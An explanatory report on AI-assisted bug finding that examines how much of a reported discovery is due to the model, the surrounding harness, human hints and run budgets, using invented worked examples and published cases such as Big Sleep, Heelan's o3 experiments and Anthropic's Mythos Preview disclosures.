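# Model, system and prior knowledge in AI-assisted bug finding

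## What goes into an AI bug-finding result

AI-assisted bug finding is the use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to search software for security flaws. The model is only the trained network, with its weights and reasoning setting. Programmers always build a harness around it (many papers call this a "scaffold"), which includes the prompts, the tools the model can call, the rule for picking files, the loop that starts each new run, and the filters on the output. The system consists of the model, the harness, the conventional security tools, and any human review that is part of the normal procedure. So when a company announces that an AI found a flaw that experts had missed for decades, the credit may belong to the model, to the rest of the system, or to something a person already knew and passed on.

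### Bugs, tools and fixes

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, so a bug with no effect on security does not qualify. The program runs the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and people commonly call each numbered entry a "CVE". Authorised organisations, many of them suppliers of the affected software, assign the numbers. Under the rules, two faults count as one vulnerability if one does harm only when the other occurs. A count of CVEs therefore depends on people's rulings as well as on the code, and is not comparable with another team's count of "bugs".

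"Zero-day" has several rival meanings. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of flaws, lists some in *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, including a vulnerability that becomes public before the vendor is aware of it and one that becomes public before a fix exists. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic use a simpler sense, a bug that nobody had discovered. This sense is the useful one for dividing credit, because a model cannot have read about a bug that was still unknown.

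Automated bug finding is much older than language models. A fuzzer feeds a program many random and unusual inputs and watches for crashes. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) reports that OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, had found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in 1,000 projects by May 2025. A program can misuse its memory without crashing, so developers usually pair the fuzzer with a memory-error detector, the best known of which is AddressSanitizer. The compiler inserts checks that halt the program with an error message the first time it reads or writes outside the memory it owns, or touches memory it has already released. According to LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation, the checks typically halve a program's speed and are not expected to raise false alarms. The detector covers only memory errors, so it would not report a forgotten password check.

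A proof of concept is an input or small program that shows a bug is real by triggering it. Running it against a program built with AddressSanitizer gives an automatic yes or no, and researchers call this kind of automatic check a crash oracle. The patch is the code change that removes the bug, and it is usually tiny. In the 920 real vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected, the median patch edits seven lines in one file, while the median codebase has 1,811 files and 613,227 lines. The ratio of the median line counts is about one to 88,000.

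### One search, from codebase to report

Carlini and colleagues describe their harness in enough detail to trace a search through it. People choose the project and prepare a container, an isolated computing environment that holds the source code and a running copy of the program. The container has no internet access.

The next step is to choose where to look. Anthropic's harness prompts the model to rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to hold interesting bugs. A file of constants gets a 1, and a file that parses raw data from the internet gets a 5. The harness then starts a separate run for each file, beginning with the highest-rated. DeepSec, an open-source scanner from Vercel Labs, picks candidate files with fixed text patterns instead of a model. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) built their study, *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, on DeepSec. Because the model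 does the targeting in one system and the harness does it in the other, there is reason not to look for a single split of the credit that applies to every system.

Next the model reads the code and produces a hypothesis about what could go wrong. The harness lets the model open files and gives it a prompt, which in Anthropic's case amounts to one paragraph asking it to find a security vulnerability in the program. A person could also make a suggestion at this stage, and the result would then depend partly on that person's input. Carlini and colleagues say that for almost all the vulnerabilities they identified, nobody intervened after the initial prompt.

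The model runs the program to test its hypothesis, adds debugging code where useful, and revises the hypothesis. It then outputs either a statement that it found no bug or a bug report with a proof of concept. The harness provides the running program and the detector. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 were real. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to how easy it is to verify memory errors with tools like AddressSanitizer, so the lack of false positives depended heavily on the detector, although the model produced the hypotheses.

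Systems discard false reports less reliably where no crash oracle applies. Anthropic's harness uses a fresh run of the same model to check whether each reported bug is real and interesting. In DeepSec, the model re-checks its own findings in a separate session and labels each one true, false, already fixed or uncertain. Galea Curmi and Wilde treat this re-check as a filter, not as independent proof, and note that it sometimes discards a genuine bug. Systems need some such filter because, as Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes, anyone can prompt a model for a plausible "problem" in seconds, but a maintainer then spends much longer showing that it is wrong.

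The model then proposes a severity rating, and people check it. Contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports, and their ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of them and were within one level in 98%. That is good agreement, but the contractors do not maintain the software, and maintainers might rate the bugs differently.

Maintainers make the final judgment on a finding, and they can be harsher. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, goes through 45 findings from an AI tool. The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, lowering the rating of one, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bugs at all. Following the advice in the remaining finding would have introduced the flaw it described. So 41 of the 45 findings (about 91%) were real defects, and five (11%) were vulnerabilities. Either figure could be presented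 as the tool's accuracy. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic itself had found when it published in April 2026, so most had not yet completed this process.

### Prior knowledge

Three different things can give a search a head start, and writers on all sides tend to run them together.

A hint is information about the particular bug, such as its file, its function, its type or the way it goes wrong. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort gave small models the exact functions in which Anthropic had already reported bugs, and often added a further hint, such as to consider "wraparound behavior". (Wraparound, which was central to one of the bugs, happens when a number grows past the largest value its storage can hold and starts again from the smallest.) Fort says these hints make his results an upper bound on what the models would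 do in a fully autonomous scan.

The expertise built into a harness can be reused on other projects because it doesn't refer to any particular bug. For example, Galea Curmi and Wilde compare a minimal prompt, which just asks for security vulnerabilities in a file, with an engineered one that adds a role for the model, a table of vulnerability categories and guidance on avoiding false reports. In some runs they also supply a call graph, which conventional analysis software computes from the source code to show which functions call which others.

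The same instruction can be expertise or a hint, depending on how it is used. "Check for wraparound" is expertise when it is one item in a checklist for every file, but a hint when someone who has read the published account of the bug attaches it to a single function. A workable test is whether somebody could have written the instruction, and aimed it at that spot, before anyone knew of the bug. The test is harder to apply when engineers tune a harness on a project whose past bugs they have studied, and a fair write-up has to state whether they did.

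The last form is what the model learned about the bug in training. If the training data included the bug, its fix or a description of it, a later "discovery" may be recall, a problem researchers call contamination. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit some old Linux vulnerabilities, it referred in a few cases to walkthroughs other people had published. A model can also draw on a text without mentioning it, so recall isn't always visible.

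Carlini and colleagues conclude that only zero-days are safe evidence, and that a model's discovery of one "must be genuine". This is nearly right, but a model might have learned from a fix to a similar flaw in a similar program. Galea Curmi and Wilde, who also worked with bugs that were not public at the time, are more careful and say they cannot rule out that the models had already seen the source code or related defects. Prior knowledge of the bug itself would invalidate the test. But if a model finds a bug because it resembles an earlier one in another program, it seems reasonable to credit the model with experience, as we would a human expert.

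### Budget

The fourth input is the budget for repeated runs, which looks just like skill in a headline. Carlini and colleagues ran their harness about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but they say that figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". The cost of the search includes all the runs, and the others produced several dozen further findings.

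The arithmetic is simple. If one run finds a given bug with probability p, and the runs are independent, then N runs find it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a strong model has p = 1% and a weak one p = 0.1%. After ten runs each, their chances of success are about 10% and 1%, so the strong model looks ten times better. After a thousand runs, the chances are practically 100% and 63%. With ten thousand runs, the weak model is also almost certain to succeed, and if each of its runs costs a tenth as much, the total cost is the same as for the strong model's thousand. A comparison that leaves out N, the number of runs, can therefore make the models look far apart or nearly alike.

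A larger budget does not always help. If p is zero because the model never follows the reasoning that the bug requires, no number of runs will find it. Runs are also not fully independent, since the same model tends to make the same mistakes. False reports increase with N too, which matters a great deal if a person has to discard them but little if a crash oracle can.

### Finding, recognising, reproducing, exploiting

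People use "the AI found the bug" for at least four achievements.

| Achievement | What the model starts with | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A whole codebase, no hint | A report of a real bug, wherever it lies |
| Recognising | The faulty function or file, perhaps with a hint | A correct account of what is wrong there |
| Reproducing | A codebase and, usually, a description of a known bug | A proof of concept that triggers the bug in the old version and not in the fixed one |
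| Exploiting | A bug that someone has already found | A working attack |

Recognising a bug in a supplied function skips the search for the one faulty line in 88,000. It also removes most of the opportunities for false reports, so a model that reports a bug in every function will still be right about the faulty one. Fort's tests measure recognising, and he says that they are not tests of discovery across a whole codebase. Yet his post concludes that "discovery-grade" capabilities are broadly accessible, which is a claim about finding. He argues that a good harness would narrow the search to the right function anyway. It might, but it would also give the model many functions with nothing wrong in them. When Fort later gave the models the repaired version of one faulty function, most of them still reported a vulnerability in it.

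Reproducing known bugs suits benchmarks because the right answer is already known. The widely used CyberGym works this way, and in its hardest setting the model isn't given the bug's description, which makes the task close to finding. Galea Curmi and Wilde point out that the two still differ, because benchmarks of known bugs often score only the chosen target, so a model that finds a different real flaw may get no credit.

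A model can find vulnerabilities without being able to exploit them reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a batch of vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but Carlini and colleagues got working exploits from it only twice in several hundred attempts. Fort objects that Anthropic's announcement combines scanning, detection, triage, patching and exploitation into a single capability. His objection is reasonable, and it also applies to replies to the announcement.

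### Model or system

The dispute centres on Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, and limited access to selected companies and open-source developers through its Project Glasswing programme. Carlini and colleagues say they used the same simple harness as in their earlier exercises, which suggests that the improvement came from the model. Fort replied that the decisive advantage lies in the system and the security expertise built into it. Each side credits the part that it makes. Anthropic builds models, and Fort founded AISLE, a company that builds such a system.

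Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes limited access as a "window of time" in which defenders could fix things before similar models spread. If a good harness gets comparable results out of models that anyone can download, attackers never had to wait, and limiting access achieves little. However, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks. Evidence that small models can recognise a flaw does not show that they can also build such attacks.

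Defenders with a fixed budget have to choose between buying the strongest model they can afford and building a system around a cheaper one. Galea Curmi and Wilde complain that prominent studies mostly test frontier models, which leaves security teams with little evidence about the cheaper models they would more readily deploy.

A test can underestimate or overestimate how dangerous a model is. A model given only a plain prompt may do much worse than it would for an attacker with a good harness and money for a thousand runs. A model that is handed the faulty function will do better than it would if it had to find that function itself. A risk rating that names only the model therefore leaves out most of what produced the result.

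## How credit can be divided in theory

Suppose a team runs four systems on the same code, with the same budget and no hints, and counts the confirmed bugs. The numbers are invented.

| | Simple harness | Rich harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 30 |
| Strong model | 40 | 45 |

The best system finds 35 more bugs than the worst. If the team changes the model first, the better model adds 30 bugs and the better harness then adds 5. If it changes the harness first, the harness adds 20 and the model then adds 15. A company that sells models could truthfully credit the model with 30 of the 35 extra bugs (86%), and a company that sells harnesses could truthfully credit the harness with 20 (57%), even though the two shares add up to 143%.

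Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* discusses a global study of deaths from oesophageal cancer, in which the shares attributed to smoking, alcohol, high body mass, a diet low in fruit and chewing tobacco add up to 115.8%. The total can exceed 100% because if a smoker who also drank would have avoided the cancer by giving up either habit, the death counts under both. Similarly, either upgrade in the table may be enough on its own to find a particular bug.

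### The interaction term

The size of the overlap is easy to calculate. Take the result with both upgrades, subtract the result with each one alone, and add back the result with neither:

45 − 40 − 30 + 10 = −15.

This is the interaction term, and the order of the upgrades matters unless it is zero. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), a paper on robot-control models, uses the same formula, averaged over many contexts. It treats a negative value as a sign that the two parts are redundant and a positive value as a sign that they complement each other.

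One way to get a single pair of numbers is to average the results from the two orders. The model gets credit for (30 + 15)/2 = 22.5 bugs and the harness for (20 + 5)/2 = 12.5, which add up to the 35 being divided. Game theorists call this the Shapley value. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) uses it for loss forecasts, where changing one component at a time also gives answers that depend on the order.

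*CO-GRAFT* (2026) explains, for AI search agents, that the Shapley value hides how parts are coupled because it divides each interaction term equally among them. Here it deducts 7.5 from each of the separate gains of 30 and 20. Suppose instead that the better model alone added 15 bugs, the better harness alone added 5, and the two together added 35. The interaction term would now be +15, but the shares would still be 22.5 and 12.5. A team that already owns the rich harness would find 15 more bugs with a better model in the first case and 30 more in the second. The team couldn't tell from the shares which case it was in, so the four raw counts are more useful to it than any division of the credit.

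An older and more radical objection to dividing credit at all comes from *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), a reprint of a 1974 paper on genes and environment. Lewontin argues that when causes interact, nobody can assign them quantitative shares of a single event. If two men lay bricks, you can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. A single AI bug report resembles the second case, because the model can't flag code that the harness never shows it, and the harness has nothing to filter until the model flags something.

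Lewontin also rejects the usual alternative of asking how much of the variation each cause explains, because the answer depends on the sample. A study will attribute most of the variation to the model if it runs ten very different models in two similar harnesses, and to the harness if it runs two similar models in ten very different harnesses. He prefers a full table of outcomes for every combination of causes.

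Few researchers have filled in such a table. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) notes that papers on AI agents rarely show directly how much of a gain comes from the harness and how much from the model, and varies both on a fixed set of tasks. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) splits a harness into five components and measures all 32 combinations. The interference between components reversed between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter one, so an interaction measured with one model may not hold for its successor. In bug finding, Galea Curmi and Wilde measured a negative interaction like the one in the invented table, in which the richer harness helped weaker models most.

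### From code to confirmed bug

The table treats a system as a black box. To see where the model and the harness do their work, it helps to split the chance of a confirmed find into three factors:

P(confirmed find) = P(the system examines the code) × P(the model flags the bug, once the system examines the code) × P(the flag survives filtering, once raised).

With invented values of 50%, 40% and 50% for the three factors, the system finds the bug 10% of the time. Human help can raise this rate without any change to the model or the harness. If a tester names the faulty function, the first factor rises to 100% and the success rate doubles to 20%. If the tester also describes the mechanism of the bug, the second factor rises to practically 100% and the success rate to about 50%. Finally, if a grader who knows the answer counts any mention of the bug, whether or not the system's own filter would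 have kept it, the third factor also rises to 100% and the success rate to about 100%.

Smaller hints help less. Naming the file guarantees that the system opens it, but the model may still skim over the relevant function. Naming the type of bug raises the second factor, but not to one, because the model still has to see how that kind of bug could happen there.

Expertise built into a harness can raise the first factor for some bugs and lower it for others. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) turned the fixes for past CVEs into 1,033 detection rules, and their harness sends the model only to places in the code that match a rule. This raises the first factor for bugs that repeat an old pattern. For one-off design flaws, which the paper excludes from its scope, the first factor is close to zero however good the model is. The results also illustrate the third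 factor. Across 14 projects, 2,933 findings remained after the model's inspection, and the system obtained evidence from running the program for 644 of them, or 22%. The other 78% are not all false, since the system sometimes cannot build an environment in which to test a finding. The score therefore also depends on how easily a program runs in a container, for which neither the model nor the harness deserves credit.

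The chain also suggests when the interaction term will be positive and when it will be negative. Suppose a better harness raises the examined share of the code from 20% to 80%, a better model raises the flagging rate from 10% to 40%, and the filter is perfect. The success rate is 2% with neither upgrade, 8% with either one alone, and 32% with both, so the interaction is +18 percentage points. The gains multiply because the upgrades act on different factors. Upgrades that act on the same factor tend to overlap, which pushes the interaction toward negative values. For example, a call graph helps a model less if the model would have worked out which functions call which anyway. The interaction therefore depends on what the harness does. Software that gets the model to examine more code should help strong models as well as weak ones, while software that explains the code should mostly help weak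 ones.

### Repeated runs

If each independent run has a probability p of finding a bug, the chance that at least one of N runs finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.1, twenty runs have an 88% chance of finding the bug, the same as a single run with p = 0.88.

Because p differs from bug to bug, its average overstates how many bugs repeated runs will find. Suppose the model has a 20% chance per run on half of the bugs and no chance on the other half. The average is still 10%, but twenty runs find about 49% of the bugs instead of 88%, and a thousand runs find only 50%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a measured example from mathematics. The small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average success rate of 27% per try. If all problems were equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten tries. It solved only 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

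Security bugs vary in the same way. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models, four times each, on 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's systems had originally found, and gave the models the files to inspect. On average, a single run found 68% of the vulnerabilities that a model found across all four runs. But with the fuller of two harness settings, 21 of the vulnerabilities were found by all ten models and 11 by none. Since an AI system had found every bug in the set, bugs that such systems miss are probably more common in ordinary code than these results suggest.

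Switching to a second model helps only if it fails on different bugs. In Iyengar's data, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another small model, Gemma-7B, had a correlation of 0.80 across problems, so the two mostly failed on the same ones. Simecek and colleagues found a modest benefit from mixing models. One run of each of their four leading models would be expected to find 68 vulnerabilities, compared with 65 for four runs of the best model.

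False reports pile up faster than finds. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) repeated identical scans five times and compared the models' reports with those of Snyk's own conventional scanner. Of 158 distinct findings that matched the scanner's, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of 161 distinct findings that did not match, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. It follows from these counts that an average run contained about 71 unmatched findings, which grew to 161 when all five runs were pooled, while the matched ones grew by 14% at most. (Some unmatched findings may be real bugs that the scanner missed.)

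One remedy is to keep only the findings that appear in every run. In Snyk's test, this would have removed 86% of the unmatched findings and only 15% of the matched ones. On the harder bugs in *HoF-Bench*, it would have discarded 62% of the cases in which a model found a vulnerability, because the model found it in some of its four runs but not all. Requiring agreement between runs filters out noise, but it also removes the rare lucky finds that repeated runs are meant to catch.

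The other remedy is a better filter. Let p now be the chance that a candidate report is right, t the share of right reports that the filter keeps, and f the share of wrong ones it lets through. Then the share of surviving reports that are right is

tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The number of runs does not appear in this formula. With p = 10%, t = 90% and f = 20%, a third of the surviving reports are right whether there is one run or a thousand. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) use this kind of ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* to argue that a weak model with unlimited attempts sometimes cannot match a single attempt by a strong one. In their programming tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten when wrong answers were penalized. Their argument does not apply when the checker is perfect, as with software that verifies mathematical proofs. A crash oracle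 is close to a perfect checker for memory errors.

### When faulty files are rare

The same formula gives poor results on a whole codebase, where p is tiny. The FreeBSD kernel code that AISLE scanned has roughly 35,000 files. If 100 of them were faulty, a model might flag 90% of the faulty files and 5% of the sound ones, which would be a good result in most tests. It would then produce 90 true reports and 1,745 false ones (5% of 34,900), so only about 5% of its reports would be right.

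On a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound files, 95% of the same model's reports would be right. Some researchers make their test sets less balanced for this reason. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025) includes a test with 1,019 vulnerable functions and 5,032 harmless ones. About one in six is vulnerable, which is still far more than the one in 350 in the example. At that rate, 78% of the invented model's reports would be right.

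Catching all 100 faulty files would raise the share of correct reports only from 4.9% to 5.4%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 34%. A second check also helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first's. With the false-alarm rate still at 5%, one that keeps 90% of the true reports and 5% of the false ones would leave 81 true and about 87 false. But Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight AI judges. If a third of the false reports fooled every checker, about 640 false reports would remain and only 11% of all remaining reports would be right.

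Checking also gets harder as the search succeeds. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI, derives that a searcher should put more effort into checking when invalid candidates are common or new valid ones are rare. Once maintainers have fixed 90 of the 100 faulty files, a second scan at the same rates would give nine true reports and about 1,750 false ones, although a sensible team would discard the false reports it had already rejected.

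### Coverage against depth

The theoretical case for the system rests on the first factor in the chain. In *System Over Model*, Fort treats bug finding as the product of two inputs, intelligence per token and the number of tokens a budget buys (a token is the fragment of text that vendors charge for). A brilliant model that reads only a few files will miss every bug in the rest, while a cheap model can read all of them.

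Suppose, for example, that a budget buys 700 file readings from an expensive model, or 70,000 from one that costs a hundredth as much. The expensive model flags 60% of the bugs in the files it reads, and the cheap one flags 10%. If there are 35,000 files, the cheap model can read each one twice and find 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the bugs, assuming the two readings are independent. The expensive model, reading 700 files chosen at random, finds 1.2%.

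But the files can be ranked instead of chosen at random. If the ranking puts more than about a third of the bugs in the top 700 files, the expensive model finds more bugs, since 60% of a third is 20%. The case for coverage therefore depends partly on bugs being hard to locate in advance. Coverage also requires a good filter, because a 5% false-alarm rate over 70,000 readings means about 3,500 false reports.

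Breunig (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, takes a similar view of spending. In proof of work, which Bitcoin uses, computers try inputs until one happens to give the required output, so whoever does more work eventually wins. According to Willison (2026), Breunig's view is that defenders have to spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will.

The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, replied that bugs are different. Enough random tries will always find the required output in a proof-of-work scheme, but repeated runs of a model eventually exhaust the lines of thought open to it, and then its intelligence is the limit. His example is a bug in how OpenBSD handles network acknowledgements. Recognizing it requires combining a missing check, a number that overflows, and a branch of the program that should be unreachable in that state. The missing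 check is harmless by itself, and p is zero for a model that never combines all three.

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) makes the case for depth mathematically. In its model, the rate of discovery falls over time as a power law with two parameters. One sets the starting rate and is higher for a faster searcher. The other sets how quickly the remaining bugs get harder to find and is lower for a more creative searcher. In the simplest such law, C/t^α, a searcher with C = 10 and α = 1 starts ten times faster than one with C = 1 and α = 0.5, but after time 100 the slower searcher has the higher rate. This result depends entirely on the assumption that speed does not affect α, which is roughly what the two sides disagree about.

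antirez makes a further claim that is easier to test. He says that weak models do sometimes report the missing check in the OpenBSD code, but only because it resembles a familiar kind of bug, and that somewhat stronger models report it *less* often because they realise that it is harmless by itself. He tried this himself and gives no counts, so it is an anecdote. If he is right, though, a raw hit rate could make the weakest model look like the best.

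An experiment could separate the two positions for any given bug. Give the weak model the right file, so that the first factor is one, and run it many times on both the faulty code and the patched control. Count only the reports that explain how the bug actually arises. If such reports are just as common on the patched code, the hits are luck, and more readings will only add more luck. If they are even slightly more common on the faulty code, p is above zero and the argument turns to cost. A model with a thirtieth of the success rate is still the better buy at a hundredth of the price, provided that something can filter its false reports. (No hits at all in 100 runs would still leave room for a p of up to about 3%.)

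One bug can't show which argument holds for bugs in general, and Fort himself reports that AISLE's known vulnerabilities include some that no model he tested found. If the coverage argument is right, the cheap model's total over many bugs should keep rising with the budget until it reaches the strong model's. If the depth argument is right, the total should level off early, leaving a group of bugs that the strong model finds within a few runs. The 11 vulnerabilities that every model missed in *HoF-Bench* look like such a group, but Simecek and colleagues used no frontier model as a detector, so a strong model might have missed them too.

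## What developers disclosed about their own discoveries

Most of what outsiders know about frontier models as bug finders comes from companies that sell a model or a system built around one. Their announcements start with a success and explain how it was achieved, so they rarely include the full set of outcomes needed to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. A few developers also ran side experiments in which they changed one thing at a time, and these are often more informative than the famous bugs.

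### Naptime and Big Sleep

Project Zero is a Google team that hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software. Two of its members, Glazunov and Brand (2024), built a harness called Naptime and used it to argue that published tests underrated language models. In one test, Meta's CyberSecEval 2, the model gets the source code of a small artificial program and must reply with an input that breaks it, without first writing out any reasoning. Naptime gives the model up to 16 steps to reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. A controller then automatically checks whether the answer works.

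Glazunov and Brand ran four models both ways. These are the average scores on tests in which the model has to overflow a buffer (write past the end of a block of memory), with 20 tries at each problem:

| Model | Meta's prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 |

For the two GPT models, the better model alone adds 0.01, the harness alone adds 0.02, and the two together add 0.81. The interaction term is +0.78, so neither upgrade helped much without the other. Glazunov and Brand attribute this to the weaker models' trouble with chaining many tool calls. But Meta's prompt also held those models back, because it did not mention that the program had a vulnerability to exploit. Adding one sentence saying so raised Gemini 1.5 Flash in Naptime from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Glazunov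 and Brand expected the same sentence to help GPT-3.5 Turbo. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had also reached 0.72, the interaction would have been only +0.27, so the missing sentence could account for about two thirds of the effect.

The headline claim of a gain of up to 20 times rests on comparing a single answer in Meta's paper (0.05) with 20 tries in Naptime (1.00), so both the harness and the number of tries differ. With 20 tries each, GPT-4 Turbo's gain is fivefold. With one try each, the gain is much larger, from 0.02 to 0.71, although one Naptime try can involve 16 steps. The harness clearly helped, but the size of the gain depends on what counts as an equal budget.

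A second set of tests, on more complicated memory errors, contained an easy crash that the benchmark's designers did not intend. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's score in Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55. On the corrected tests, the interaction between the same two models and the harness is +0.16.

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a collaboration between Project Zero and Google DeepMind, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find a bug in the database engine SQLite. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory bug in widely used software. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

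The team had designed Big Sleep for variant analysis, in which a researcher starts from an earlier fix and looks for similar bugs that the fix missed. The team collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones by hand. It then gave the agent the description and text of a change and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. The successful run started from a large change, which the agent interpreted as a correction to how SQLite plans certain queries. The bug it found was only loosely related to that change. The change was not a fix for this bug, and the team does not describe it as a security fix.

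The change was not a hint by the test proposed earlier, because somebody could have directed the agent to that code before anyone knew of the bug. It still largely determined where the agent looked, because the agent started in the query-planning code. Google's team got the idea of searching SQLite from a less serious bug that another team's AI system had found there earlier in 2024.

SQLite's own programmers also deserve some of the credit. They had written a check that stops the program when a supposedly impossible value appears, and Google's team gave the agent a test build with such checks switched on. According to Google Project Zero, the agent's account of what it was trying to trigger was vague, and its input set off a slightly different bug from the one it was targeting. The agent explained the cause well only after the program had crashed. But it began with more knowledge of SQLite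 than the researchers had, and in some runs it went straight to the feature that exposed the bug without looking anything up.

The team then tried to find the bug with a conventional fuzzer and failed after 150 CPU-hours. It noted that the existing fuzzing setups had either left out the affected component or contained an older version of it, and that the fuzzer was poorly suited to a text language like SQL. The researchers thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as the model. They do not report how many changes they tried, how many runs failed or what the search cost, so readers can't calculate the success rate per run.

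### Heelan's hundred runs

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published his failures along with his successes in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He used o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with no tools, no agent loop and no way to run the code, a setup he calls "no scaffolding". In this report's terms, he still had a harness, because he wrote the prompt, chose the code and ran the same query 100 times.

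Heelan had been auditing ksmbd, a file-sharing server inside the Linux kernel, and had already manually found a use-after-free bug, in which a program keeps using memory it has released. To see whether o3 could find the same bug, he selected code by a rule that an automatic tool could follow. He took the code that handles one type of request, every function it calls down to a depth of three, and the code that receives requests. This came to about 3,300 lines.

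The rule is general, but he already knew the bug when he set it. He picked the type of request that contained the bug, and a depth of three because the model needed that much code to reason about the bug. His prompt also told the model to look for use-after-free bugs, explained how ksmbd works and what an attacker could do, and urged the model to report nothing rather than something false. The model was therefore always given the right code and a hint about the type of bug.

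Even so, o3 found the bug in only 8 of 100 runs. It reported no bug in 66 runs, and Heelan counts 28 false reports. (These figures add up to 102, perhaps because a few runs produced two reports.) Despite the warning, false reports outnumbered true ones by 3.5 to 1, and Heelan had to judge the reports himself because he had no crash oracle.

Heelan gave the same task to two of Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the bug in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Because only the model changed, this is a cleaner comparison than most companies have published, and Heelan interprets it as a two- to threefold improvement. But the counts are small. Two equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 about one time in five, and zero in 100 runs isn't firm evidence that Sonnet 3.5 is worse than Sonnet 3.7.

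Heelan then gave o3 the code for every type of request at once, about 12,000 lines, or 3.6 times as much as before. It found the known bug in only 1 of 100 runs. But in the output of the other runs, he found a report of a similar bug that he had not known about, CVE-2025-37899, in the code for logging off. He estimates that there was about 1 true report for every 50 false ones.

Nobody knew about this bug, so the prompt could not have hinted at it directly, but it suited the bug well because Heelan had written it for a closely related one, of the same type and involving the same piece of memory. He had also picked the server and knew enough to recognise one good report among some fifty bad ones. Heelan in turn learned from o3's report that his proposed fix for the first bug was inadequate, because of something he had exploited in an earlier bug but had not thought of here.

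The experiment also shows that a failed repetition is weak evidence that a model can't find a bug. If a model finds a bug in 1% of runs, 37% of batches of 100 runs will miss it. Someone who repeated Heelan's larger test with the same model could easily have concluded that o3 couldn't find the original bug.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Disclosures grew from single bugs to hundreds in February 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software. According to The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic placed the model in a virtual machine with debuggers and fuzzers, but gave it no instructions for using them and no information to help it spot flaws. The company said the model worked "out-of-the-box", without custom harnesses, according to SC Media's *Anthropic* (2026).

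This means that no expertise was written into the prompt, but it doesn't mean the model worked without a harness. A fuzzer finds bugs by itself, and a model that runs one and reads the crashes is using decades of other people's work. The search also focused on memory corruption, where a crash oracle can detect bugs.

People did much of the remaining work. Cyber Security News reports that the model removed duplicates and re-ranked the crashes, while Anthropic's researchers validated every vulnerability and at first wrote the patches by hand. As the findings grew in number, the company brought in outside researchers to help. The figure of "more than 500 validated" therefore counts the vulnerabilities that passed human review, and it doesn't show how many candidates the reviewers rejected.

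*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reported 22 Firefox vulnerabilities found in two weeks of work with the same model. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity. Its rating is better evidence of severity than a model developer's own, because Mozilla has to deal with the bugs.

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 account of Mythos Preview is the most detailed of these disclosures. The harness runs Claude Code, the company's general programming agent, through the steps described earlier, from rating the files to a final review. Carlini and colleagues say they assign one file to each agent mainly so that a thousand runs don't find the same bug hundreds of times. The final agent's main job is to drop bugs that are real but trivial.

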